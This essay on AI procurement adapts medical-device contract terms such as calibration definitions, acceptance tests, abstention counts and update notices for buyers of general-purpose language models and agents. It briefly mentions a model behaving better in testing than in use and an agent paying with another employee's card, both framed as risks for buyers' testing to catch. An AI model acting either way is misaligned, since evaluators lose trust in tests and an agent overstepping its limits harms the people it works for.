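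### How much current models guess

Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, publishes a figure that comes close to what "acknowledge uncertainty" might mean in practice. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model can answer or admit that it does not know. The firm then calculates what it calls the hallucination rate:

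rate = wrong answers / all responses that were not correct

In autumn 2026 the rates differed enormously between leading models.

| Model | Share of missed questions on which it gave a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

When GPT-6.2 Astra could not answer correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of responding with "I don't know". Gemini 4 Argon gave a wrong answer in about 1 in 25 such cases. This difference is important for a benefits office whose staff cannot check every answer.

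But the rate leaves out the questions a model gets right, so it is not the chance that an answer is wrong. Three imaginary models, each asked 1,000 questions, show how misleading the rate can be on its own.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Rate | Coverage | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 900 | 59 | 41 | 59% | 95.9% | 6.2% |
| Model B | 500 | 295 | 205 | 59% | 79.5% | 37.1% |
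| Model C | 300 | 28 | 672 | 4% | 32.8% | 8.5% |

Models A and B have the same hallucination rate, but an answer from B is six times as likely to be wrong. Model C has by far the lowest rate, yet its answers are slightly more likely to be wrong than A's, and it declines two-thirds of the questions. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. A buyer whose contract set only a maximum hallucination rate could therefore end up with a model that can answer very few questions and declines the rest.

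The figure also does not measure calibration, because the test does not compare stated probabilities with outcomes. It does not measure guessing directly either, because a wrong answer may come from something false the model learned in training, and a lucky guess counts as a right answer. Results can change with the effort setting, and a model that can search the web or an agency's own files may do much better than one that relies on memory. A low rate on general facts may not carry over to questions about a city's parking rules.

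Even with these limits, Artificial Analysis has a defined measure and a fixed test, which the truth-seeking principle lacks. But the gap between models, from 4% to 59%, cannot show that some comply with the principle and others do not. The test's questions have settled answers, and the duty to acknowledge uncertainty applies only where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. To object to a model's wrong guesses on the test, an agency would have to rely on the separate duty to prioritize accuracy, for which GSA's final clause requires only reasonable efforts.

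## Which medical requirements could a general-purpose contract adopt?

A buyer could turn seven medical requirements into enforceable contract terms if the contract covers a bounded task with answers that staff can check. Examples include sorting benefit claims into three categories and extracting expiry dates from contracts. "Helping staff with their work" would not qualify, because nobody could say what share of the answers was right.

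| Term | Evidence | Who pays | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of use | A description of the task, inputs, users and exclusions | Supplier | The supplier's terms exclude the task, or the system cannot process the listed inputs |
| Meaning of each confidence output | A definition that a test can check | Supplier | The system displays a score or label that the supplier has not defined |
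| Test on the buyer's own cases | Answers compared with verdicts agreed by staff | Buyer; supplier for repeats after a failure | The interval's lower limit or the coverage is below the agreed minimum |
| Count of abstentions | A record of every test case, including blanks | Supplier | The worst-case accuracy is below an agreed floor |
| Test of staff and system together | Staff decisions with and without the system | Buyer | Staff do worse with the system than without it |
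| Monitoring with a trigger | A monthly sample of checked answers | Buyer for the checks; supplier for repairs | Results cross the trigger and the supplier misses the repair deadline |
| Notice and retesting | Release notes and a repeat of the acceptance test | Supplier, unless the buyer caused the change | The supplier changes the model without notice, or the new version fails |

Medical sources propose most of these terms in some form, but usually leave the parties to set the pass marks and divide the costs. The costs and failure conditions in the table are therefore inferences, based mainly on who controls the evidence.

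### Sample clauses for hospitals

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) has the most complete set of ready-made contract wording, with 17 sample clauses for buying any kind of AI, including office tools such as ChatGPT and Claude. The guide is voluntary and comes from a coalition of US hospitals, insurers, device makers and other health organizations.

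In the council's sample performance clause, the vendor guarantees a minimum accuracy, measured by a stated method, and the parties fill in the minimum and the method. But the clause gives the hospital an automatic credit only for downtime. The suggested credit is 5% for each 0.1% shortfall in availability. A hospital that copied the clause and received too many wrong answers would have to rely on its general right to terminate for breach. A buyer should add a credit for accuracy below the guaranteed minimum.

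Law firms that advise hospitals give similar advice. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care AI Vendor Agreements Checklist* recommends specific performance metrics instead of broad accuracy guarantees, along with defined testing requirements and suitable remedies.

*Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* comes closest to covering stated confidence. Anthony Kelly proposes a "minimum evidence package" that lists, for each promise about a model, the evidence, who produces it, who verifies it, what counts as a breach, and what happens after a breach. The evidence includes calibration measures and the abstention rate. Kelly describes the package as a governance agreement, not a legal contract. He defines a breach as a material departure from the model's performance at deployment. A model that was badly calibrated at deployment could therefore stay that way without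 a breach, so a contract also needs a fixed minimum standard for calibration.

### Saying what the system is for

A statement of use should name the task, document types, language, users and excluded cases. Morgan Lewis' *Terms and Conditions May Apply* (2026) advises health care providers to require documents on a tool's intended use, limitations, performance and validation methods.

The council's sample clause on use protects the vendor by letting the hospital use the system only for the named purpose. The clause would help the hospital only if the vendor also promised that the system is suitable for that purpose, which is how a medical device's intended use works.

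The buyer should also check whether the supplier's standard terms cancel the promise. According to *Regulating the drafting fiction*, a review of official guidance on software that writes medical notes, Ontario's guidance advises health organizations to be cautious if a vendor disclaims use in "high-risk contexts", since health care usually is one. A benefits office has the same problem if its supplier's terms exclude decisions about public assistance.

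### Saying what "90%" means

Humpherys and Jones propose that developers specify the possible answers, how people established the right one, the population, and the mix of cases that a stated probability assumes. They wrote this for medical models, but a claims office needs the same information.

If a system marks a claim "complete, 90%", the figure could mean that a trained caseworker would agree in 90% of such cases, that the office eventually approves 90% of such claims, or that nine of ten sampled answers matched. An office that confused the first meaning with the second might greatly overestimate how many claims it will pay. A workable definition would be "Of the answers marked 90%, the buyer's review panel will confirm the category in 90%." This wording is an inference from Humpherys and Jones's proposal, and a test can show whether the system meets it.

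The contract should also state what staff or software will do with the model's probability estimate. Humpherys and Jones warn against an insurance rule that pays for a scan only if a serious diagnosis is more likely than not, because a smaller chance can justify the scan. Similarly, a 30% chance that a claimant faces eviction may justify urgent review, even if "routine" is the most likely category.

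### A worked acceptance test

Hospitals have good reason to test on their own cases. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* reports warnings that developers may overstate their products' benefits, and recommends independent tests on unenriched data, in which cases appear in their ordinary proportions. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a UK program in which the vendor's preset threshold would have recalled 48.3% of women for further tests, compared with 13.0% after local calibration.

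Suppose a city wants a language model to sort benefit claims as complete, missing documents or needing a caseworker. The city draws 800 recent claims at random, no more than one per claimant. Two caseworkers sort each claim independently without seeing the model's answers, and a third settles disagreements. The city sets the pass marks before the test begins.

Like the US federal purchasing rules, the FDA recommends hiding test data from a model's developers. This is harder with a model that runs on the supplier's computers, because the city has to send the claims there. The city can send them without the right answers and prohibit the supplier from using them for anything but the test. The council's sample clauses already bar suppliers from using customer data to train or validate models without consent.

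The contract requires answers marked at least 90% confident to be right at least 90% of the time, and the lower limit of a 95% Wilson interval for their accuracy must be at least 90%. The model marks 500 of the 800 answers as at least 90% confident.

| Right answers out of 500 | Observed share | 95% Wilson interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 460 | 92.0% | 89.3% to 94.1% | Supplier fails |
| 464 | 92.8% | 90.2% to 94.8% | Supplier passes, with the lowest possible score |
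| 475 | 95.0% | 92.7% to 96.6% | Supplier passes |

A supplier with 460 right answers out of 500 fails the interval test, even though 92% is more than 90%, because the sample is too small to rule out a true rate slightly below 90%. The interval test makes it much harder for a weak model to pass by luck. A model with a true rate of 88% has about a 9% chance of scoring 90% or more on 500 answers, but less than a 0.1% chance of passing the interval test.

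The interval test would also usually fail a model that only just meets the standard. A model with a true rate of 92% would pass about 29% of the time, while one with a true rate of 95% would pass about 99% of the time. To give the 92% model an 80% chance of passing, the city would need about 1,670 confident answers. A supplier with such a model might reasonably offer to pay for a larger test.

A supplier that fails this test has not proved its claim, but the claim may still be true. To show that the true rate is below 90%, the city would need the whole interval to lie below 90%, which happens at 436 right answers or fewer. A fair contract could let the city refuse the system at 463 or fewer but claim damages only at 436 or fewer. This two-level rule is an inference, and none of the hospital guides proposes it.

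### Why the test needs a minimum coverage

A supplier could pass the test with a nearly useless system. If the system marked only the 35 easiest claims as confident and got them all right, the lower limit would be 90.1%, but staff would still have to decide the other 765.

The remedy is to require a minimum coverage, meaning the share of all test claims that the model marks as at least 90% confident. With a minimum of 50%, the model must mark at least 400 of the 800 claims. If it marks exactly 400, at least 372 must be right. The model can leave hard claims unmarked only if it still marks at least 400, and marking hard claims to reach 400 could leave fewer than 372 right. In the worked example, the model marked 500 claims, or 62.5%, so it meets the minimum.

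*Clinical Performance and Implementation of AI-Enabled Paediatric Ophthalmic Screening*, a review of eye-screening tools for children, similarly recommends that purchasers require good calibration at thresholds chosen in advance, escalation of uncertain cases, and minimum targets for the share of images the software can grade. Applying this idea to confident answers from a language model requires a small inference.

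The buyer can derive the minimum from its costs. If the system costs $2 per claim and a caseworker costs $6, the system has to handle at least a third of the claims to pay for itself, before counting the cost of errors.

The test still treats "90%" and "99%" alike. If the model marked all 500 answers 99% and got 475 right, it would pass, although it made 25 errors where 99% accuracy would mean only five. The city could test the 99% answers separately, but proving 99% by the same rule takes at least 381 answers with no mistakes. It would be easier to bar the supplier from displaying any figure it has not proved, so that the screen shows "90% or more" instead of "99%".

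### Counting the answers that never came

For some tasks, the buyer cares more about abstentions than confidence scores. Suppose a company tests a system by asking it for the expiry dates of 400 contracts. The system gives 360 dates, of which 342 are right, and returns nothing for the other 40 contracts. The supplier can advertise 95% accuracy, but the worst-case figure, which counts every abstention as an error, is 85.5%.

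The contract should define an abstention to include refusals, blanks, time-outs and answers such as "the date is unclear". Otherwise, the supplier could choose which of them not to count. The definition should exclude blanks for contracts that have no expiry date, because a blank is then the right answer. The company still has to assign someone to read the 40 contracts.

### Testing staff and system together

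A system can pass a test of its own performance and still make the office that uses it worse at its job. Humpherys and Jones want developers to test whether users understand the output and make good decisions with it, not just whether they like the display.

In a claims office, caseworkers could sort one random set of claims without the system and another with it. The second set should include some of the model's known errors, so that the office can measure how many of them the caseworkers catch. If they catch 30 of 40, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 59.8% to 85.8%, enough to show that they catch more than half.

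A supplier will resist a guarantee that depends on the buyer's staff, with some justification, because the supplier hasn't caused the failure if caseworkers skip their training or approve everything. The fairest remedy is probably to let the buyer leave the contract without penalty rather than claim damages. The buyer should pay for this test, since it also measures the buyer's own training and procedures.

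Contract terms about a product cannot guarantee that each answer is correct. *Regulating the drafting fiction* concludes that vendor assurance reduces uncertainty about a product but does not replace the clinician's check of each note. If 95% of confident answers are correct, one in 20 is still wrong, and the office has to decide which of those errors staff must catch.

### Monitoring with a trigger

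*Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* argues that many health care AI projects fail at procurement, partly because contracts leave the duty to monitor drift undefined and contain unenforceable performance guarantees. The council's sample clause addresses this by requiring the vendor to monitor performance and notify the hospital, within a suggested 48 hours, if it falls more than an agreed amount below the baseline. The vendor must also revalidate the model at least once a year.

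That division of work suits a vendor that receives the true outcomes. The supplier of a general-purpose model usually does not know which claims it sorted wrongly, so the buyer has to check a sample. Suppose staff check 100 confident answers a month and raise an alarm if 84 or fewer are right. If the true rate is still 90%, they would raise a false alarm in about 4% of months. If it has fallen to 80%, they would raise the alarm in about 87% of months. A fall to 88% would usually go unnoticed for several months.

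An alarm should first lead to a larger test, not termination, because some alarms will be false. *Ethical and legal challenges of integrating artificial intelligence into paediatric surgery* recommends setting thresholds in advance that trigger a pause, an investigation and a correction, with use resuming only after the correction. During a pause, staff at a claims office would sort every claim themselves, so the office must keep enough trained people to do it.

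### Notice before the model changes

An update can invalidate an acceptance test even if it improves the model. *Beyond overall accuracy* describes a new version of Lunit's software for detecting tuberculosis on chest X-rays. The median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61, so keeping the old threshold would have increased the share of healthy people wrongly flagged from 54.2% to 76.9%. Recalibration restored the intended sensitivity of 90%, but the new version was then not significantly better than the old one at clearing healthy people.

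The council's sample clause requires the vendor to send detailed release notes at least 30 days before an update, install the update in the customer's test environment first, let the customer delay or reject it, and help the customer return to the old version. For urgent security patches, the council suggests 72 hours' notice. It also warns that major updates sometimes reset a customer's settings to the vendor's defaults. A city that had set its threshold at 90% should therefore check that setting as well as the model after a major update.

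Repeating the acceptance test on stored cases is an established idea in medicine. *The EU AI Act*, an advice article for health care facilities, gives the example of a hospital that validates vendor updates on its own past cases before adopting them. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* adds that contracts should give health systems access to version histories, independent audits and the right to pause use. A buyer that retests often should add new cases each time, because a supplier that repeatedly receives the same 800 claims could tune its model to them.

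Sometimes the buyer causes the change. In the UK breast screening program, the share of women recalled roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography equipment, and the program needed a separate threshold for each software version. A city that redesigns its claim form could disrupt a language model in the same way. The city should then pay for the retest, since the supplier did not cause the problem.

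### What happened when hospitals bought AI

The best evidence on the practical burden comes from a study of a £21 million program to put AI into 66 English hospital trusts, organized in 12 regional networks. For *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (2025), Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues interviewed 51 people, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents.

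NHS England expected the networks to agree contracts by November 2023. The three networks the researchers studied most closely signed in March, May and September 2024. Digital Health's *It's harder than expected to implement AI in the NHS, finds study* (2025) reports contracting delays of four to ten months. The tools were in clinical use at 24 of the 66 trusts by November 2024 and at 43 by June 2025.

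Each network received between four and nine bids, and some members of the selection panels doubted that they could tell the bids apart. Several said the volume of technical documents made it harder to reach an informed decision. Interviewees thought that seeing the tools work on local systems might have helped. These findings support using a short test on the buyer's own cases rather than a longer questionnaire, although the researchers did not compare the two.

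Disputes also took time. All the networks received queries from unsuccessful suppliers, and some of these suppliers alleged bias or brought legal challenges. Setting a numerical test in advance might make contract decisions easier to defend, but losing suppliers could then challenge the test's method, sample and verdicts.

The program made funding conditional on baseline data, but seven of the ten networks in the study still had trouble supplying the required monitoring data quickly, often because staff had to link records from several systems. A city should therefore confirm that it can collect the monthly sample before writing the trigger into a contract.

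A smaller case suggests that acceptance tests can work. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* reports that testers first found two functional faults, including a missing "For research purposes only" label, and the developer fixed them. The model then missed preset thresholds in what the testers called calibration testing, although one of the measures was discrimination. After the testers sent a written report, the developer spent the following month expanding the training data and changing the model. The buyer's side learned of the weakness before clinical use, when it was easiest to correct.

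None of this proves that strict terms lead to better results. Ramsay and colleagues could not study the effects on patients or costs because the tools arrived so late.

### Can small buyers afford it?

Most of the expense is staff time. If two caseworkers each review 800 claims at ten minutes per claim, the test takes about 267 hours. At $40 an hour, that is about $10,700, not including the cost of settling disagreements.

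Suppose the test stops an office from buying a model whose confident answers are right 85% of the time instead of 95%. Suppose also that the model gives confident answers on 62.5% of claims and each error costs $20 to correct. An office that handles 50,000 claims a year would then avoid about 3,125 errors and save $62,500. An office that handles 2,000 would avoid 125 errors and save $2,500, which is less than the test costs. This calculation leaves out the harm to people whose claims are handled wrongly, and avoiding that harm could justify the test even for a small office.

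A smaller test costs less but is more likely to fail a good supplier. With 100 confident answers, a supplier needs 96 right to meet the same rule. A model whose true accuracy on confident answers is 95% would fail more than half the time, and a supplier that understood this might not bid.

Small buyers can share the cost instead. According to *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Canada Health Infoway selected nine approved vendors of note-writing software through a competitive process, so each clinic did not have to search from scratch. In the English program, suppliers had to qualify for a national framework before they could bid. Several towns with similar claim forms could likewise pay for one test together, though the UK mammography figures show why each town should still check a small local sample.

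The Health Sector Coordinating Council also recommends less work for small and rural organizations and for systems whose failures would do little harm. It accepts that some buyers can rely on the vendor's tests for low-risk updates, and notes that a separate test system always costs money.

A supplier with thousands of customers cannot easily let each of them block an update, because it would have to keep many old versions running and secure. It may raise its price or refuse the term. Foley & Lardner's *Key Contractual Considerations for Health AI and Hospital Collaborations* explains that hospitals may prefer to renew manually so that they can reassess performance, while AI start-ups tend to want automatic renewal. A buyer that cannot get a veto over updates could ask for manual renewal after an annual test, which costs the supplier much less.

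For a small buyer with little bargaining power, the cheapest useful terms are probably the statement of use, the definition of each confidence output, the count of abstentions and notice of changes, because a supplier can write them once for all its customers. The full acceptance test makes more sense when the buyer handles many cases, or when a single wrong answer could make someone lose their income or home.

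## Where do the medical assumptions fail?

Medical device rules work because the task is fixed, testers can usually determine the right answers, and a qualified person is available to handle doubtful cases. Buyers of general-purpose AI often cannot rely on any of these conditions. But hospitals cannot always rely on them either, and regulators already accept this in medicine, so it is a poor reason to reject the same methods elsewhere.

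| Assumption | In medicine | In general-purpose use |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed intended use | Mostly holds | Fails when staff choose the tasks |
| A population to draw test cases from | Mostly holds | Fails when users adapt to the system |
| A version that changes only when declared | Mostly holds | Often fails for models run by the supplier |
| One answerable manufacturer | Mostly holds, with growing exceptions | Often fails |
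| A duty to report harm | Exists, but follow-up is patchy | Exists mainly for very large harms |
| An agreed reference standard | Often weak | Better for some tasks, missing for others |
| A professional with time for doubtful cases | The professional exists; the time may not | Both may be missing |
| Outcomes that become known | Often late or incomplete | Often never |

### Assumptions that fail mainly outside medicine

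A manufacturer offers a retinal device for one task and one group of patients, so its error rate has a clear meaning. Doctors may use the device for something else, but they can tell from the labeling which use the figures describe. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's call for task-specific tests suggests that, even in medicine, generative AI does not fit the assumption of one defined use well.

When a city gives its staff a chatbot, the staff choose the tasks. Suppose the model gets 98% of document summaries right but only 70% of spreadsheet formulas. If nine in ten requests are for summaries and the rest are for formulas, its overall accuracy is 95.2%. If staff start asking for as many formulas as summaries, overall accuracy falls to 84%, even though the model's accuracy on each task has not changed.

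The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would make developers publish the intended uses of their most advanced models. This would help the city only if the published uses were narrow, because a use as broad as "writing and analysis" would cover both the summaries and the formulas.

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines approval regulation, in which a firm must test a product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. The regulator must be able to identify the product, which can be difficult with general-purpose AI. Researchers can combine the experiences of thousands of people with the same hip implant because the implants are alike. Two companies that build assistants on the same language model may give it different instructions, documents and tools, so one company's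 error rate may be a poor guide to the other's.

The second assumption is that testers can draw cases from the population the product will serve. The IDx-DR trial did this by enrolling patients in primary care. Patients elsewhere may differ, but using the software does not change their retinas.

People who write to a language model can change what they write once it is in use. Suppose a city tests a model on a properly drawn sample of past benefit claims, and the model correctly sorts 95% of them as complete or incomplete. An advice website then publishes a template letter that the model always marks as complete. If 20% of claimants use the template and half of those claims lack a document, accuracy falls to 86%.

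Device manufacturers in the US generally need a new FDA review before making a significant change, unless an authorized change control plan covers it. A law firm that uses a model hosted by its supplier has no such protection unless its contract provides it. Suppose the model correctly answers 92% of each type of question the firm asks. To save money, the supplier starts sending 40% of the questions to a cheaper model that gets 80% right. Overall accuracy drops to 87.2%, but the product's name and interface stay the same.

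The Great American AI Act would require a new report after a "substantial modification", so developers might not have to report smaller changes. Carpenter and Ezell point out that it is hard to say which changes create a new product, because further training or new surrounding software can alter a model's behavior.

Medical device law also holds one company responsible for the whole product, including parts it bought from others. An airline's chatbot may combine a developer's model, another firm's search tool, a consultant's instructions and the airline's own policy pages. If it gives a passenger the wrong refund deadline, the developer can blame an outdated page, and the airline can blame the model for ignoring the newer page. Carpenter and Ezell note that companies deploying a model may be unable to test it as rigorously as its developer can, partly because they cannot see proprietary information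 about it.

Hospitals that build their own models are an exception within medicine. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, argues that Congress should write specific rules for models that academic medical centers develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He thinks regulators shouldn't treat these models as commercial devices or leave them unregulated.

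The duty to report harm differs mostly in scale between medical devices and general-purpose AI. A US device manufacturer must report even a single death that its product may have caused. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The White House's AI task force has also told developers to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

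But lawmakers often have much larger harms in mind. *The Frontier Act*, a July 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 tenants the wrong deadline for an appeal and each loses $2,000. The total loss of $20 million, spread over 10,000 separate conversations, would fall far outside that definition.

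Medicine's follow-up duties are also imperfect. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. A buyer should not assume that a supplier will do follow-up work just because it has promised to.

### Assumptions that are already weak in medicine

Medical reference standards often depend on specialists who disagree. Some general-purpose tasks have much better standards, because anyone can check whether an invoice total is correct or a program passes its tests.

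Other tasks have no correct answer to check the model against. When two pathologists disagree about a tumor, they disagree about a fact, which a better test or the patient's later health may settle. But if a model recommends closing a branch office, two managers may disagree about the advice because they weigh the employees' jobs differently against the savings, and no test can settle that. If the model adds that it is "80% confident" in its recommendation, nobody can check the figure. The company can still test parts of the advice, such as whether the model calculated the savings correctly.

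Human review is also unreliable in medicine, since clinicians often accept wrong advice from AI. But a hospital usually has someone qualified to take a doubtful case. Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug and device regulation relies on licensed professionals and the threat of lawsuits to control how people use approved products, and that similar institutions for AI are still at an early stage.

A small landlord who asks a chatbot about an eviction notice may have nobody else to ask. If the chatbot abstains by expressing uncertainty and recommending a lawyer, the case still has not reached anyone who will decide it.

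Qualified staff can still have too little time to review the cases a model defers to them. Suppose a model answers 10,000 customer emails a day and defers 5% of them to staff. Reviewing those 500 emails at six minutes each takes 50 hours. Two people working eight hours each would have less than two minutes per email. They will either build up a backlog or approve the model's drafts with little thought.

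An employer that rejects a candidate because of a chatbot's summary will probably never find out how well that person would have done the job. Medical outcome data are often incomplete too, but an untreated cancer usually becomes evident eventually.

Sometimes a model's errors show up only in unusual circumstances. Suppose a model reviews contracts and misses a harmful clause in 100 of them. If one contract in 50 ever leads to a dispute, the company will discover about two of the errors. Unless it pays a lawyer to reread a random sample of the contracts, it could conclude that the model is excellent.

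These weaknesses are real, but they do not count against medical methods in particular. Anyone who rejects an acceptance test for a language model because caseworkers disagree about one claim in ten would also have to reject many studies of imaging devices. A buyer without its own test would usually have to rely on the supplier's benchmark scores, whose reference standards may be no better.

### Agents that act over many steps

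An agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching, editing files and sending messages. Agents raise a problem that most medical devices don't. A retinal device gives one result per patient, so its stated probability and the eventual diagnosis concern the same question. The buyer of an agent cares whether the whole task succeeds, but the agent may state its confidence only for individual steps.

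Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to rebook a business trip and gets each step right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 steps are right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

Errors may not be independent, though. If they all occur on the same 5% of trips, perhaps those with unusual visa rules, 95% of trips will be free of errors. If no trip ever has more than one error, every trip will have exactly one. In general, where pᵢ is the chance that step i is right,

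max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ)) ≤ P(all steps right) ≤ smallest pᵢ

For this agent, the chance of a flawless trip could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 95%, even if its confidence at each step is perfectly calibrated.

The agent may also correct itself. If it notices and repairs half of its errors, and the rest are independent, about 60% of trips will end up free of errors. Some errors, such as a misspelled calendar note, will not matter. Others can spoil everything that follows. An agent that reads the wrong date at step two may then book the wrong flight, hotel and car without making another mistake.

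This undermines the usual rule for deferral. Suppose the company tells the agent to ask a person whenever its confidence in a step is below 90%. If its confidence is 95% at every step, it never asks, although nearly two-thirds of its trips contain an error if the errors are independent. For a 90% chance of a trip without errors, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

Abstention also becomes riskier once the agent has started. When a retinal device rejects a photograph, the patient's eye is no worse than before. An agent that cancels the old flight and then stops because it is unsure about the new one leaves the traveler worse off than if it had never started. The company should require approval before payments, cancellations and other steps that are hard to reverse, however confident the agent is. Requiring it at all 20 steps would probably lead staff to approve most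 of them without looking.

A buyer can restore much of the medical approach by counting each finished task as one case. If an agent completes 160 of 200 test trips correctly, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate is 73.9% to 85.0%. The buyer can also have the agent estimate its chance of success before each trip, then compare those estimates with the results.

Such tests cost more than grading short answers. The company needs a realistic copy of its booking system so that a failed test does not cancel a real flight. Graders need to read the agent's log as well as check the result, because an agent could book the right flight with another employee's credit card.

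### Would an FDA for AI supply the evidence?

Some researchers want a public regulator to require evidence before developers release general-purpose models. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws lessons from the FDA for foundation models, which are large models that other products build on. The FDA can approve a developer's test protocol in advance, which makes it harder for the developer to pick a favorable measure after seeing the results. *Safe before sale* also argues that an assessment should consider where people will use a system, how competent they are, and whether they can opt out. An error rate that is acceptable for experts who check every answer can be dangerous for members of the public who cannot.

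*Certified Safe* (2024) also supports seriously considering approval for the most advanced models, but recommends several other measures first. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues for independent testing and cites drug trials as a precedent. The precedent is a loose one, because drug companies usually sponsor their own trials, while the regulator sets conditions for them and reviews the data. Hatheway's proposal for independent researchers with their own funding and computing power would go further.

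The AI Now Institute (2024) found that the FDA's approach fits best when applied to specific applications, where testers can most easily check whether a product is safe and effective. It warned that the difficulties may be intractable for foundation models.

Carpenter and Ezell see two main obstacles to approving frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. The first is enforcing the tests and restrictions. The second, which they consider perhaps the most important, is that AI evaluation lacks the large samples and well-defined risks of medicine. Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and know how to measure it, but catastrophic risk from AI has no established indicators. A model might also behave better in a test than in use.

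They do not conclude that approval is impossible. When US drug law began in 1906, regulators could not block most drugs before sale, and the present system took most of a century to develop.

These doubts about measurement apply much less to the errors most buyers face. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe from a sample of ordinary size, but wrongly sorted benefit claims are common and easy to define, so a city can estimate their frequency that way.

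Lyons (2026) makes a broader objection in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, arguing that a drug's risks are bounded and measurable, while a language model has "unknown unknowns", so a government certificate would give a false sense of security. This is persuasive against certifying a model as safe for every purpose. But a tester can measure a model's error rate on a random sample of claims without understanding its billions of parameters, just as researchers can measure a drug's side effects without fully understanding how the drug works.

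*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an article in the newsletter Out of Control, objects that developers do not design models for one specific use, and contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months for which a model is often current. Evidence about a model does age quickly. However, the figure for drugs covers everything from discovery to registration, so it is weak evidence of how long an approval test for AI would take.

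The idea became a political issue in the United States in 2026. *Out of Control* quotes Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, as saying that developers might have to release advanced models only once they are "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". The White House chief of staff then softened this position. The resulting executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. That part of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing.

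These checks provide little of the evidence a buyer needs. The government assesses a model's cyber capabilities through a classified process, so buyers cannot read the results. The assessment also measures how useful the model is to an attacker rather than how often it makes errors such as misreading an invoice.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that government approval of AI models already exists in practice. It notes that OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and released the model broadly after the administration agreed. The Cato Institute (2026), which opposes FDA-style approval, complains that there is no clear public standard for what makes a model safe. Without one, a buyer can learn from the approval only that officials allowed the release.

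Proposals for stronger oversight have multiplied since the summer. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the company's request for mandatory testing protocols, independent assessment and evaluation before deployment. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill to give the government that power.

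By December, Congress had three further proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare.

| Proposal | Who would test | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Refuse approval, which a developer would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards and block models |
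| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |

None of these is law. Meanwhile, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, but the commitment is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the audits (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

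All three bills mainly address dangerous models. A model could pass such a review and still be badly overconfident about tax rules. An approval system would help ordinary buyers more if it also required developers to publish error rates and calibration results for common tasks, although each buyer would still have to check its own cases.

### How far can a buyer get by narrowing the use?

A buyer can often remove all these difficulties by limiting what the model does. A city that uses a language model only to sort benefit claims has a fixed use, past claims to test the model on, and caseworkers who can agree on the right answers. It can set aside staff time for doubtful claims and use the contract to require notice of changes to the model. It can also limit an agent to a few reversible steps. This fits the AI Now Institute's finding that FDA methods work best for specific applications.

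The reply is less convincing for an organization that wants a general assistant than for a claims office. If staff used a chatbot for 300 different tasks, testing each on 500 cases would require grading 150,000 answers, which would take 25,000 hours at ten minutes each. The organization could test the five uses that could do the most harm and tell staff to treat all other output as an unchecked draft. But most uses would remain untested, and staff might not follow the rule unless the software enforced it.

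Narrowing the use does not reveal hidden outcomes either. An employer that restricts a model to screening applications for nursing jobs still will not learn how the rejected nurses would have performed. It could hire some of them at random to find out, though few employers would accept the cost.

A single buyer will also often miss rare failures. If a model makes a disastrous error once in 10,000 claims, most offices that handle 2,000 claims a year will see none that year, but 500 such offices will together see about 100. A regulator that received reports from all of them could spot the pattern. Buyers could share their findings voluntarily if their contracts with the supplier allow it.

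A contract also protects mainly those who sign it. A patient benefits from the FDA's rules without negotiating anything, but a claimant whose application the city's model wrongly rejects usually cannot enforce the city's contract with its supplier. Even if the city refuses to pay or switches suppliers, the claimant may still have lost the rent money. Protecting claimants would require a right to have a person reconsider the decision, which either the city or a law could give them.
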